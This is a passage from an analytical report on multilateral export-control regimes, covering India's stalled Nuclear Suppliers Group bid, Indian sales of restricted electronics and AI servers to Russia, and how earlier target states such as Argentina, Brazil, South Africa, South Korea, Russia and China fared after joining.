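By 2024 the opposition looked broader. Hibbs, who spoke to participants, found that "a significant number" of members did not favour admitting India or Pakistan. They included important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region, some of which officially supported India in principle. This was partly because working-level officials were concerned about how India had behaved in the clubs it had already joined. Hibbs does not name or count the governments, so outsiders cannot check the claim. But states that want good relations with India had reason to keep quiet about their opposition, which gives the claim some credibility. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, similarly lists persistent opposition from China "and select European states".

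The two findings can both be true because they concern different years. In 2016, India might have been admitted if China had changed its position. By 2024, China would still have had to change its position, because neither applicant can join without an understanding between China and India, but other members would then have had to decide whether they meant what they had said in joint statements.

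### What the waiver leaves to gain

The 2008 waiver is much of the reason neither side treats India's membership as urgent. It already lets NSG members sell India nuclear goods for its inspected civil facilities, so membership would do little to improve India's supply of fuel, equipment or engineering services. India has reached cooperation agreements with at least ten NSG members. India also does not need membership to protect the waiver, because the members can revoke it only by consensus.

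India's nuclear trade has continued to grow without NSG membership. In July 2026, during a visit by Modi, Australia agreed to sell India uranium, 12 years after the two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Dutta (2026), in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, points out that India's absence from the NPT had long made exporters deeply cautious, but Australia overcame its caution while India was still outside the NSG.

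A seat would still give India more than the waiver does. India would have a vote on the guidelines and control lists, where it now has only a right to be consulted, and it would see other members' export refusals. It could also press to end the rule that only NPT parties may receive enrichment and reprocessing technology, and Hibbs expects it to do so. India could not remove that rule alone, because this also requires consensus. But governments that value the rule have a reason to keep India out, and so do governments that expect to want tighter rules later, because India could block them.

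Prestige probably matters more to India than any of this. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to the NSG, and India wants a permanent seat on the council. Hibbs (2016), in *Club Rules*, suggested that membership could validate India's quest for equal status with the five. He also observed that most members evidently thought exempting India from the trade rules was a smaller matter than admitting it. The exemption let India buy from members, while admission would let it help write the rules.

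The waiver also reduced what the suppliers could gain by admitting India. India already had an export control law and followed the group's guidelines, so the suppliers had most of the restraint they wanted. They still lacked regular exchanges with Indian officials about suspicious buyers and refused sales. That gap matters to a group that depends on shared information, but it has not persuaded the members who doubt that India should join.

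### The bid in 2026

India has pressed its application less hard since 2016. American officials told Hibbs that India's interest in early admission faded during Donald Trump's first term, and that it did not strongly urge the Biden administration to make the bid a priority again. From 2022, according to Indian media, India raised the matter with China, and its foreign minister publicly repeated that India expected to join. Yet NSG participants said in 2024 that they felt no pressure from India or China to speed up a decision.

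The NSG has also said less about India in public. After its plenary in Latvia in June 2018, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2018) reported that it was still discussing the requests for participation and the question of states outside the NPT, and that it had discussed its relationship with India. The chair's statement from the July 2025 plenary in Cape Town (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2025) mentions none of these, though it is much shorter, and members may well have discussed India in private. In May 2026 Argentina, by then the chair, reviewed the plenaries of 2023, 2024 and 2025 for a conference of NPT parties. Its *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026) covers changes to the control lists, a review of enrichment technology and a seminar with African states, but not the pending applications. By early December 2026 the group had announced no decision on India.

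Jordan and Namibia, like India and Pakistan, have applied to join the NSG and are still waiting. As of late 2024, the group had made no membership decision since 2018. Jordan and Namibia are parties to the NPT, so the treaty cannot explain their delay. The NSG is already the largest of the four clubs, and its members have discussed whether further expansion would make it less effective, especially if they are unsure that a candidate shares the group's purpose.

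European governments still speak warmly about India's membership. When Modi visited Bratislava in June 2026, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to it, as reported in The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The news agency behind the story treated this as support for the bid. But the joint statement, quoted at greater length in India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, expresses "continued support" for a permanent Indian seat on the Security Council and does not use the word "support" about the NSG. A government could take a constructive approach and still ask for criteria or more time.

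The larger change came in December 2025, when India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which opened nuclear power to private companies. The act also removed a rule that let plant operators recover accident costs from suppliers of faulty equipment. Officials in supplier countries had blamed that rule for holding up the planned American and French reactors. *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune in August 2026, describes New Delhi's intention to bring in private and foreign investors. If reactors now get built, India will have removed the main barrier itself, and the argument that it needs an NSG seat for its energy supply will be weaker still.

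China and India have partly repaired relations since 2024, after years of tension along their Himalayan border. Indian commentators had hoped this would revive the bid. But China has not publicly withdrawn its demand for a formula covering all states outside the NPT, and NSG members have not agreed on one in the ten years since the 2016 Seoul plenary.

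## India as a member: what it gained and how it behaved

Some of the NSG governments that doubt India have attended meetings with it in the three clubs it did join. Most of what happens in those meetings is secret, but more is publicly known about what India gained after joining and where Indian companies have sent sensitive electronics since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### What India gained

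| Gain | Date and size | Was membership legally necessary? | Likely effect of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider American licence exception | August 2018; India became the 37th country in the favoured group | No | Strong |
| Large American drones | October 2024; contract for 31 aircraft, about $3.5 billion | No | Helpful |
| Longer range for the BrahMos missile | March 2017; from 290 km to about 450 km | No | Helpful, perhaps decisive |
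| BrahMos exports | January 2022; first contract, about $375 million | No | Incidental |

India's clearest gain was fuller access to a US licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The exception lets American companies ship many controlled goods to favoured countries without applying for a licence each time, as long as the buyer accepts certain conditions in writing. India already qualified for a narrow version. On 3 August 2018 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved India into the group eligible for the fuller version, which covers goods that the United States controls for several reasons at once.

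In its Federal Register notice, BIS cited India's membership of three clubs and its status as a "Major Defense Partner", a title Washington had given it in June 2016, as reasons for adding it to the group. BIS decides which countries belong in the group, so it could have added India without any club membership, but membership gave BIS a reason it could also apply to other countries. BIS also dropped one of its two national security licence requirements for India when it recognised India's entry to Wassenaar.

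The exception does not cover missile technology for any country, and American companies still needed a licence to send India many nuclear-related goods. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, stressed that American manufacturers would benefit because they could sell more efficiently to Indian technology companies and the Indian military, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2018).

Large drones were harder for the United States to sell. The MQ-9B, a long-endurance surveillance and strike aircraft, falls into the MTCR's Category I, which covers items that members should nearly always refuse to export. Washington agreed in 2017 to sell India an unarmed naval version, but the two governments did not conclude the deal. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones flying slower than 800 km/h as Category II items, which face less strict controls. India signed a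 contract for the MQ-9B four years later.

Membership probably made the sale easier to defend in Washington, but the American reinterpretation did more to enable it. The reinterpretation also applied to non-members. In November 2020 the United States approved the sale of the same aircraft to Taiwan, which has never belonged to the MTCR.

### The BrahMos missile

BrahMos is a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia have developed together since 1998. For years its stated range was 290 km, just under the MTCR's threshold. The threshold did not bind India, but Russia, as a member, had to apply the guidelines to the parts and technology it supplied. India tested a version with a range of about 450 km less than nine months after joining the MTCR.

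Indian defence officials credited membership with removing the limit on the BrahMos missile's range. This is legally doubtful, because the guidelines treat members and outsiders alike. The BrahMos warhead also weighs only 200 to 300 kg, so Russia could probably have treated even the longer-range missile as a Category II item and approved its share of the work at its own discretion. Still, the timing suggests that membership made a political difference. Russia would have found it harder to explain to the other members why it was helping a non-member build a missile that crossed the range threshold.

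Hibbs writes that shortly after India joined the MTCR, it partnered with Russia to produce an advanced long-range cruise missile, and that Western governments which had supported India's membership criticised this. Hibbs does not name the missile, but the description fits the longer-range BrahMos.

India does not seem to have broken any rule, because it was the importer and the decision to license the transfer was Russia's. The critics may have expected India to move away from Russia after joining, but they had not made that a condition of entry.

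India found its first foreign buyer for BrahMos in the Philippines, which signed a contract in January 2022 and received the first missiles in April 2024. The export version keeps the 290 km range. The sale required the agreement of Russia, India's partner in developing the missile, and a buyer willing to risk American sanctions on purchases of Russian arms. It did not require MTCR membership, since no club rule stops an outsider from exporting missiles. If anything, membership restrains India as a seller, because the no-undercut policy now applies to it.

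### The government's hopes for space and defence

The Indian government had hoped for more than this. In the answer to parliament that predicted easier access to space technology (Ministry of External Affairs, *Missile Technology Control Regime*, 2016), the minister also said that membership would help India "move up the technology value chain" by encouraging joint ventures to manufacture in India, including in defence. Asked separately about missile exports, he described domestic measures, such as faster clearances and encouraging manufacturers to set aside part of their output for foreign buyers, and did not present exports as a result of joining.

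India hoped membership would bring it space technology, but it had already successfully flown a rocket with its own cryogenic engine in January 2014, more than two years before it joined the MTCR. American policy also remained an obstacle for years after India joined. In January 2025 the Biden administration was still announcing changes to its missile export policy that it said would help commercial space cooperation with India.

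The defence results are closer to what the government wanted, though they also had other causes. The United States was looking for partners against China, and India was a large arms buyer looking for alternatives to Russia. Both would have been true even if Italy had kept blocking India's entry to the MTCR.

### Restricted electronics for Russia

The main public test of India's conduct came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain restricted exports to Russia and drew up a Common High Priority List of 50 types of goods that the Russian arms industry needed most, such as integrated circuits and machine tools. India did not join these measures.

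By 2024 India was Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology after China. The Star's *India is now Russia's No. 2 supplier of restricted technology* (2024), a Bloomberg report, cites American and European officials who said that Indian exports of these goods to Russia exceeded $60 million in both April and May, about twice the level earlier in the year, and reached $95 million in July. India supplied almost a fifth of the sensitive technology reaching Russia's military industry, according to WorldECR's *India becomes second-largest supplier of restricted tech to Russia* (2024).

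The United States had already sanctioned a few Indian companies. It listed Si2 Microsystems in November 2023 over American integrated circuits and Crynofist Aviation in February 2024 over allegedly deceptive exports of American goods, according to the Indian magazine Businessworld. On 30 October 2024 it listed 19 Indian companies and two Indian individuals in a package of nearly 400 targets. A State Department official said that no earlier package had hit so many Indian companies, according to VOA.

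The US Treasury listed 15 of the 19, and its *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) describes what each had sent. The State Department listed the other four.

| Indian company | What the United States says it did |
|---|---|
| KDG Engineering | Sent more than 1,500 shipments, including data transmission equipment and connectors |
| Emsystech | Sent more than 800 shipments, including integrated circuits and capacitors |
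| Innovio Ventures | Supplied at least $4.9 million of electronic equipment, including drones |
| Denvas Services | Helped Russia obtain American microelectronics for weapons; several Russians managed it |
| Lokesh Machines | Sent dozens of shipments of machine tools and worked with a sanctioned Russian agent to import Italian ones |
| Shreya Life Sciences | Sent hundreds of shipments, including servers designed for AI |
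| Ascend Aviation | Sent more than 700 shipments, including aircraft parts |

The number of shipments is a poor guide to their importance. Ascend's 700 shipments included only a little over $200,000 of goods on the priority list, according to the State Department, as reported in Business Today (2024). Shreya's trade was much larger.

### How AI servers reached Russia through a drug company

Between April and August 2024, Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai maker of generic medicines, exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers, worth $300 million, to Russia. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) found the sales in trade data for a Bloomberg investigation, *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*. The 998 servers with available specifications all contained Nvidia's H100, then one of the most powerful AI chips on sale. This server model normally holds eight H100s, so Russia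 would have received about 8,000 from those 998 servers.

According to the full text, carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024), shipping records listed Malaysia as the country of origin for at least 834 of the servers, and India imported 1,407 of the same model from Malaysia between March and August. Documents listed a Dell subsidiary in India as the importer and another in Singapore as the supplier. Shreya then sold servers to two Russian trading companies. One, Main Chain, was registered in January 2023, and its general director had held the same position at a tourism agency and a tour operator.

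Shreya was an unlikely exporter of AI servers, but it had long experience in Russia. It started in Moscow in 1995, and a Russian state bank that funds the defence industry held most of its debt. It began shipping computer hardware in September 2022 with a consignment worth about $755,000. The United States later sanctioned its first Russian customer and a related company, two months after Shreya had stopped dealing with both. Dell said it had ended sales to Russia in February 2022 and required its resellers to follow export controls.

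If the officials' totals for June and August were similar to those for the months around them, India exported roughly $350 million to $400 million of restricted goods from April to August. If Bloomberg's figure is right, Shreya's servers would account for most of that, and for much of India's rise to second place. The comparison is rough, because the officials and Bloomberg may have counted different goods. The Treasury valued Shreya's shipments at only "tens of millions of dollars" three days after Bloomberg's report, and did not explain the difference.

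This makes India's inaction harder to excuse. Any customs service would find it difficult to stop thousands of small shipments of cheap components, but a drug company exporting servers at about $260,000 each is much easier to notice.

### A breach of club rules, or a refusal to join sanctions

On 2 November 2024 India's foreign ministry spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, defended the listed companies and transactions as "not in violation of Indian laws", Businessworld reports. He cited India's membership of the three clubs and its enforcement of UN sanctions. India has long opposed sanctions that the UN has not imposed, and the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, has imposed none on Russia over Ukraine.

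In December 2024 American officials told the listed companies in India that the United States would treat any priority-list export to Russia as a diversion to the war effort, even if the buyer was civilian. Conventus Law's *US-India Discussion On Sanctions* describes the meeting and reports that an Indian minister told parliament on 20 December that the companies had not broken the rules of any of the three clubs.

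On the public evidence, the minister may well have been right. Some members of the clubs agreed on the priority list, but no club adopted it. Russia belongs to Wassenaar, the MTCR and the NSG, and could have vetoed such a list in each under the consensus rule. Many of the listed goods are ordinary electronics that no club controls.

Wassenaar's rules on unlisted goods do not help the critics much either. In 2003 its members agreed to control unlisted dual-use goods meant for military use, but only when the goods are going to a destination under a UN arms embargo or a regional embargo that the exporting state has accepted. Russia is under no UN embargo, and India has not accepted the European one. India also did not have to report selling listed goods to Russia, because Russia is also a member.

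Wassenaar's control list, which India copied into its own, includes computers above a certain level of performance. If Shreya's servers were above that level, Shreya needed an Indian licence to export them, whatever India thinks of sanctions. India would then either have approved about 1,000 AI servers for Russia or have failed to carry out the enforcement that Wassenaar expects of its members. Bloomberg calls the exports legal in India because India is not party to the Western sanctions, but neither Bloomberg nor the Treasury reported how the servers compared with the Wassenaar threshold.

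The MTCR's catch-all rule requires every member to have the power to stop a sale, but not to use it whenever another government asks. Critics could still point to this rule as well, because the Treasury describes integrated circuits as critical to Russia's precision-guided weapons, and some Russian missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

India could probably have stopped at least some of these exports, because its own catch-all rule extends to military use. It chose not to treat Russia as a destination that called for this. India thus refused to share other members' policy towards Russia, which is different from breaking a rule it accepted when it joined.

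Turkey is in the same position. In the same package, the Treasury listed 14 companies and nine people, most of them in Turkey, for helping to supply the Russian military. It also listed other Turkish companies for shipping integrated circuits and machine tools. Turkey belongs to all four clubs and joined them years before India joined any. It has not adopted the Western sanctions on Russia either. Western governments could reasonably be disappointed in India, but they had little reason to expect club membership to make a state follow sanctions agreed elsewhere.

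The case against India is stronger when judged by the clubs' purpose. Wassenaar's members say they want to prevent build-ups of arms and dual-use goods that threaten international stability, and Russia was using such goods to fight a war of conquest. A member that shared the others' view of that war would have found a way to act. India could answer that Russia was still a Wassenaar member with the same vote as the United States, and that the members had never agreed to treat it as a threat.

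### India's response in 2025 and 2026

India gave the complaints some attention. People familiar with its position told Bloomberg in October 2024 that it had looked into companies Washington had named and acted where necessary. Shreya was not one of them. A senior American official, however, said New Delhi had shown little engagement. David O'Sullivan, the EU's sanctions envoy, blamed the growth in trade less on Indian policy than on Russia's need to spend the rupees it had earned selling India oil. After the October sanctions, India's foreign ministry also said it was working with other departments to make companies aware of export controls, The Wire reports.

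The steps India made public in 2025 were mainly guidance and updates, including the new handbook for exporters and the revised SCOMET list. These help companies follow Indian law if they want to, but they do not restrict exports that the law already allows. Figures for licences refused or companies prosecuted over sales to Russia would be better evidence, but the government has defended its record by citing its laws and memberships instead.

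That defence had hardly changed by July 2026. When Amnesty International alleged that Indian companies were supplying military components to Israel, the foreign ministry replied that India's dual-use exports follow national laws and international obligations, according to Hindustan Times' *India’s dual-use exports comply with international obligations* (2026). A senior official had given Bloomberg a similar answer about Russia in 2024.

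Earlier that month, the United States had removed RRG Engineering, Lokesh Machines, Galaxy Bearings and Shaurya Aeronautics, four of the 19 companies, from its sanctions list. Shreya was not among them. The Pioneer's *US removes four Indian Firms from Russia related sanctions list* (2026) calls this a positive development for relations between the two countries. The New Indian Express' *US de-lists four Indian companies sanctioned over Russia links* (2026) notes that the Treasury gave no reasons. American law lets a listed company petition for removal, so the companies may have persuaded the Treasury that they had stopped the trade. The decision is therefore weak evidence that India's government had tightened its controls.

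### Behind closed doors

India's most visible role in a club was chairing Wassenaar in 2023, when the war in Ukraine had made agreement difficult. Russia was blocking decisions in all three clubs it belonged to, including the choice of the next chair. India was evidently acceptable to Russia as chair. *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's chapter in the SIPRI yearbook covering that year, reports that very few states appear to have been.

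The plenary, which Ambassador Jaideep Mazumdar chaired in Vienna on 30 November, had modest results. Members adopted new controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components and updated those on high-performance electronics, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement. During India's year as chair, nearly 20 non-members attended the first technical briefing held for them since 2018. India then handed the chair to Italy on schedule, a small achievement in a year when the MTCR apparently could not agree on its next chair.

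Wassenaar members did not agree on controls for the most important new technologies. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology, and the Dutch trade minister expected it to block controls on advanced chipmaking equipment too. As chair, India could not overrule a member, so these failures are little evidence of how it behaved. There is no public evidence that India took Russia's side. Having a chair that both Russia and the West could accept may have kept Wassenaar working, though Russia may also have accepted India because it did not expect India to press it.

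The most direct criticism comes from an official of an NSG government, who told Hibbs that "India has been difficult" inside the three clubs. The official gave no details, because all four clubs have confidentiality rules. "Difficult" could mean that India blocked changes to the control lists, sided with Russia, argued for developing countries' access to technology, or was slow to answer questions. Some of these would be serious for a club that works by consensus, while others would be ordinary diplomacy.

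Hibbs connects the remark to wider doubts among working-level officials about whether India is like-minded, meaning that it shares the clubs' purpose and will act on it, so the complaint probably reflects more than one diplomat's irritation. But it comes from governments that were also deciding whether to admit India to the NSG, and India cannot rebut it publicly without breaking the same confidentiality rules. Outsiders do not know how India has voted, how promptly it reports refusals, or whether it has approved sales that another member refused. They also cannot easily compare India with other members, because many of them also neglect their reporting.

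The other members can see much of this. Most NSG governments also belong to the three clubs that India joined, and their officials have watched it there since 2016. They are therefore better informed than any outsider, and India's behaviour in those meetings may count for more in its NSG bid than its foreign ministry's public statements.

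## Other former targets: Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Russia and China

Other target states joined supplier clubs before India. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea entered the MTCR between 1993 and 2001, Russia helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement, and China joined the NSG. Several of them gave up more than India did, and enough time has passed to see how their bargains turned out.

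### Argentina hands over a missile

Argentina's air force developed the Condor II, a ballistic missile, after the country lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. It was meant to carry up to 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) some 600 miles (nearly 1,000 km), but it never flew. The involvement of Iraq and Egypt as partners made the project more alarming. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993), Argentina had sent Egypt 14 rocket engines, and Argentina's defence minister, Oscar Camilion, did not know whether they had stayed there.

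President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989, moved the Condor project to a new civilian space agency in 1991 and announced that the project's factory would close. The United States offered to sponsor Argentina for MTCR membership if Argentina also gave up all sensitive Condor material for disposal.

Argentina sent a large shipment through Spain in January 1993, but American officials said key parts were missing. The newspaper's sources said hard-line air force officers were holding them back. After much American insistence, the government produced more parts in September, including two guidance systems, three computers and launching equipment. Washington was still asking for an X-ray machine, a grinder and a mixer for solid fuel, and some drawings and software. Argentina wanted to keep the factory equipment in storage until it knew whether the plant could do civilian work.

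American officials could check this concession against a list. If a guidance system was missing, they could withhold their support until it was handed over. A promise to stop developing missiles would have been much harder to verify. Surrendering drawings and software is less reliable, because somebody can keep a copy, and no government can hand over what its engineers have learned.

Camilion said openly that Argentina wanted the right to buy sensitive technology in return. He mentioned satellites and supercomputers, which he was sure the country would need by the end of the decade. Argentina joined the MTCR later in 1993. In 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Camilion said that any future missile would stay within the MTCR's limits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-proliferation organisation, lists no active ballistic missile programme in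 Argentina since the Condor. NASA launched an Argentine-built satellite from California in 2000.

### South Africa's launcher and Brazil's

South Africa gave up the most. According to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Missile and Nuclear Milestones*, in 1989 it tested a large missile based on Israel's Jericho, and in 1990 and 1991 it dismantled the six nuclear weapons it had built. It joined the NPT in 1991 and cancelled its ballistic missile work in 1993. It also had a space launcher programme, which fell into the MTCR's strictest category.

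In October 1994 South Africa and the United States signed an agreement in Pretoria (U.S. Department of State, *U.S. and South Africa Sign Missile Non-Proliferation Agreement*, 1994). South Africa promised to follow the MTCR's export guidelines and set out how it would end the launcher programme. It could still bring in foreign rockets temporarily to launch satellites, if both countries agreed that a launch would not help spread missiles. The following month, the State Department committed $500,000 to help demolish the buildings at Rooi-Els, a rocket motor test site (NTI chronology, 2011).

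South Africa applied to the MTCR that December. The members accepted it on 13 September 1995, once they were satisfied with its export controls, according to the SA Communication Service's *South Africa Becomes a Member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (1995). The government hoped its defence companies would now find joint ventures in other member states. An American rocket put South Africa's first satellite into orbit in 1999, according to FAS.

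Brazil joined the MTCR a month after South Africa and kept its satellite launcher, the VLS. Brazil's past gave other governments plenty of reason to object. Bowen (1996) recounts in *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* that the armed forces ran the space programme in the 1980s, and that two Brazilian companies used technology from its research rockets to develop ballistic missiles, some with a planned range of 1,000 km. Brazilian engineers had also reportedly helped Iraq extend the range of its Scud missiles.

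The United States had therefore persuaded other MTCR members to stop supplying the launcher. In 1989, for example, it campaigned against a proposal by the French company Arianespace to give Brazil rocket motors and the ability to make them as part of a bid to launch two Brazilian satellites. By the early 1990s, work on the VLS had almost stopped, mainly because Brazil lacked guidance technology. When an MTCR mission visited in 1992, the space programme was the most sensitive issue, according to a cable from the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992).

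In February 1994 Brazil created a civilian space agency to take over the programme from the military commission, and announced that it would follow the MTCR guidelines. In August 1995 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso declared that Brazil neither had nor intended to build long-range missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction. The Senate passed an export control law on 5 October, with penalties up to imprisonment, and the MTCR admitted Brazil six days later. Members required Brazil to have ended its SS series of ballistic missiles as a condition of admission.

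In May 1995 the Clinton administration determined that Russia had transferred advanced missile technology to Brazil. American law called for sanctions, but the administration waived them to encourage Brazil to join the MTCR.

It is unclear why Brazil could keep a launcher when South Africa could not. One possible reason is that South Africa's launcher was more closely tied to the country's missile work with Israel, while Brazil's grew out of civilian research rockets. But the difference was small, because Brazilian companies had drawn on the same rockets for their missiles. Brazil may instead have bargained harder.

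Bowen attributes Brazil's change of policy partly to the embargo and partly to its hope for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, an ambition India shares. Argentina's decision to scrap the Condor also made the change easier, because it removed one of Brazil's main reasons for building its own missiles. Nothing similar has happened between India and Pakistan.

Brazil was already in the MTCR but still had not joined the NPT when Secretary of State Warren Christopher urged it to do so in early 1996, according to a cable from the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1996). The United States could no longer make the treaty a condition of MTCR membership, but Brazil ratified it anyway in July 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ceremony Marking Brazilian Accession to the NPT* (1998).

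Brazil did not adopt a supplier state's outlook after becoming a member. Brockmann and Héau report that in 2023, when Russia would accept few countries as chair, Brazil chaired both the MTCR and the NSG. As MTCR chair, it called for a balance between controlling missile technology and the right to obtain it for legitimate purposes. Target states had made a similar argument from outside the clubs, but Brazil made it while keeping two of them running.

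### South Korea negotiates a longer range

South Korea, an American ally, agreed with Washington in 1979 to limit its missiles to a range of 180 km in exchange for American missile technology. That limit left much of North Korea out of reach. In 1995 South Korea asked to change the terms, and the talks took five years (Wagner, 2001, *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership*).

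On 17 January 2001 South Korea announced new guidelines that allowed missiles with a range of up to 300 km and a payload of up to 500 kg, the MTCR threshold. The guidelines also allowed it to develop civilian rockets of any range and build longer-range missiles for research. The same day, the U.S. Department of State's *S. Korea's New Missile Guidelines Balance Security, Non-Proliferation* (2001) announced American support for South Korea's "immediate membership" of the MTCR. The members admitted South Korea on 26 March, as Arms Control Today's *South Korea Joins MTCR* (2001) reports.

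This was an odd concession, because it allowed South Korea longer-range missiles than before. The new ceiling met the condition that Washington had set for new members in 1993, but the United States had raised the old ceiling to that level. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States had already concluded that South Korea wanted membership so that it could build missiles able to reach all of North Korea and gain access to other members' rocket technology.

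The two governments raised the ceiling to 800 km in 2012, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*, and dropped it in 2021. They did not need the other members' agreement. A condition that one sponsor attaches to entry lasts only as long as that sponsor wants it to. South Korea has meanwhile become an established member of the clubs. It took over as chair of the Wassenaar plenary for 2026, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's December 2025 announcement.

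### Russia and the end of CoCom

During the Cold War, Western states used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep arms and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had little purpose after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, and negotiators agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

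Unlike CoCom, which had named its adversaries, Wassenaar was open to Russia. Its members agreed to prevent build-ups of arms and technology that could destabilise a region, whoever the buyer was. Russia was also a large arms exporter, so the other members had good reason to want it bound by the same rules.

The United States made its support conditional on Russia limiting arms sales to Iran. On 30 June 1995, Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a confidential document in Moscow, known as the aide-memoire. According to Arms Control Today's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal*, Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would finish delivering existing orders by the end of 1999. Russia gave Washington a list of those orders, which reportedly included tanks, torpedoes and a submarine, so that it could not later present new sales as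 existing orders.

In return, the United States backed Russia as a founder of the new club. It had also reviewed the listed orders, judged that they did not require sanctions, and assured Russia that it would not impose any over them. According to the Clinton Library, a State Department official said at the time that the two countries had resolved "completely the issue of Russian arms sales to Iran".

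Russia did not fully keep the agreement. In 1999 it told the United States that it would miss the deadline and asked for more time. The United States refused, but the deliveries continued. The Congressional Research Service found that Russia had also agreed to about $200 million of arms sales to Iran between 1996 and 1999. Early in 2000 Iran began to receive five Russian transport helicopters that were reportedly not on the list.

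In October 2000 the New York Times published parts of the aide-memoire, and Republican senators accused Gore of ignoring American sanctions law. The next month Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote that Russia would withdraw from the agreement on 1 December because of the publicity. *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese 2000) reports that an American official called the publicity a "pretext" and said that Moscow simply wanted to be free to sell.

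The agreement probably reduced Russia's arms sales to Iran for about five years. The State Department maintained that the agreement had limited the number and quality of weapons reaching Iran, and Anthony Cordesman, a defence analyst who had worked for a Republican senator, called the violations minor.

But the United States could no longer withhold membership. Russia had been a full member of Wassenaar since 1996, more than three years before its last deliveries to Iran were due, and nobody could remove it without its consent. When Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to Ivanov about the sales in January 2000, she warned of sanctions under American law, which the United States could have threatened even if Russia had never joined.

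### Working around Russia's veto

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its membership caused the other members much more difficulty. The MTCR and the NSG failed to agree on public statements after their 2022 and 2023 plenaries. Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major additions to its control lists since 2022, according to a June 2026 SIPRI background paper.

Routine work has continued. At the December 2025 Wassenaar plenary, members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, and removed certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. Russia's objections have mattered most for newer technologies.

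The other Wassenaar members cannot expel Russia. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion and that Russia would have to agree to it. The other members could leave and found a new club, but many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, and CSIS warns that some members might not follow, turning "Wassenaar minus one" into "minus several".

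Other member states have kept Wassenaar but bypass it when Russia blocks a proposal. Suppose a government proposes a control on a certain type of quantum computer. Experts from the member states discuss the wording in Vienna as usual, and Russia blocks it. Governments that support the control then add it to their own national lists. In 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway were among those that adopted or tightened national controls on advanced technologies, most often quantum computers and semiconductors.

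In September 2024, the United States added an incentive for other countries to match its export controls. *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners* (Fortnam, 2024) describes a new exception to American licensing. If a country controls an item in the same way as the United States, American companies can ship that item there without applying for a licence each time. CSIS counted 11 eligible countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for each one.

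The European Union followed in September 2026, when the European Commission added equipment for making and testing chips, and some advanced computing chips, to the EU's control list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update covered commitments EU members had accepted within Wassenaar as well as changes the clubs had formally agreed. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of developments in 2025, attributes the spread of such parallel controls to the Russian veto.

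The workaround is quicker than waiting for Russia, and a state that adopts the controls gains no power to block later ones. It also has drawbacks. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained of an increase in unilateral decisions that were inconsistent with one another. Several countries outside Wassenaar copy its official list, and they will not pick up controls that exist only in national laws. Wassenaar's reporting rules cover only items on its own lists, so they do not require members to report refusals of other items.

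The change makes India's seat in Vienna less valuable as more of the important decisions on chips move to national lists and American exceptions. Neither India nor South Korea was among the 11 countries in the CSIS count.

The United States has also weakened Wassenaar. SIPRI notes that in March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to its meetings. Even before the war, adding a technology to the list could take up to three years. Still, Russia's conduct is the clearest warning in the record about admitting a former target under the consensus rule. Its veto did little visible harm for 26 years, but when the relationship broke down, the other members had no remedy.

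### China, admitted by one club and refused by another

In 2004 the NSG admitted China and the MTCR turned it down. China had the same government and export control system in both cases, so differences between the clubs must partly explain the outcomes.

China promised to follow the MTCR guidelines in the early 1990s, repeated the promise in 1994, and published a control list for missile technology in 2002. Its application to join stalled because members had doubts about what Chinese organisations were still selling, including to North Korea. China's applications to the Australia Group and Wassenaar also stalled. SIPRI attributes this to members' continuing concerns about China's exports, and adds that China gradually lost interest.

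China exported reactors and could undercut the NSG's members more easily from outside the group than from inside it. The NPT also recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state, so admitting it raised none of the questions about treaty status that later held up India's bid. Missile exporters have no equivalent treaty, so the MTCR's members had little to judge China by except its promises and its poor record.

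This explanation is incomplete, because China's nuclear exports to Pakistan were also controversial. NSG members probably thought they could treat those sales as earlier deals that would end. The missile sales were continuing, and a government that could not or would not stop them before joining was unlikely to do so afterwards.

### Reactors for Pakistan

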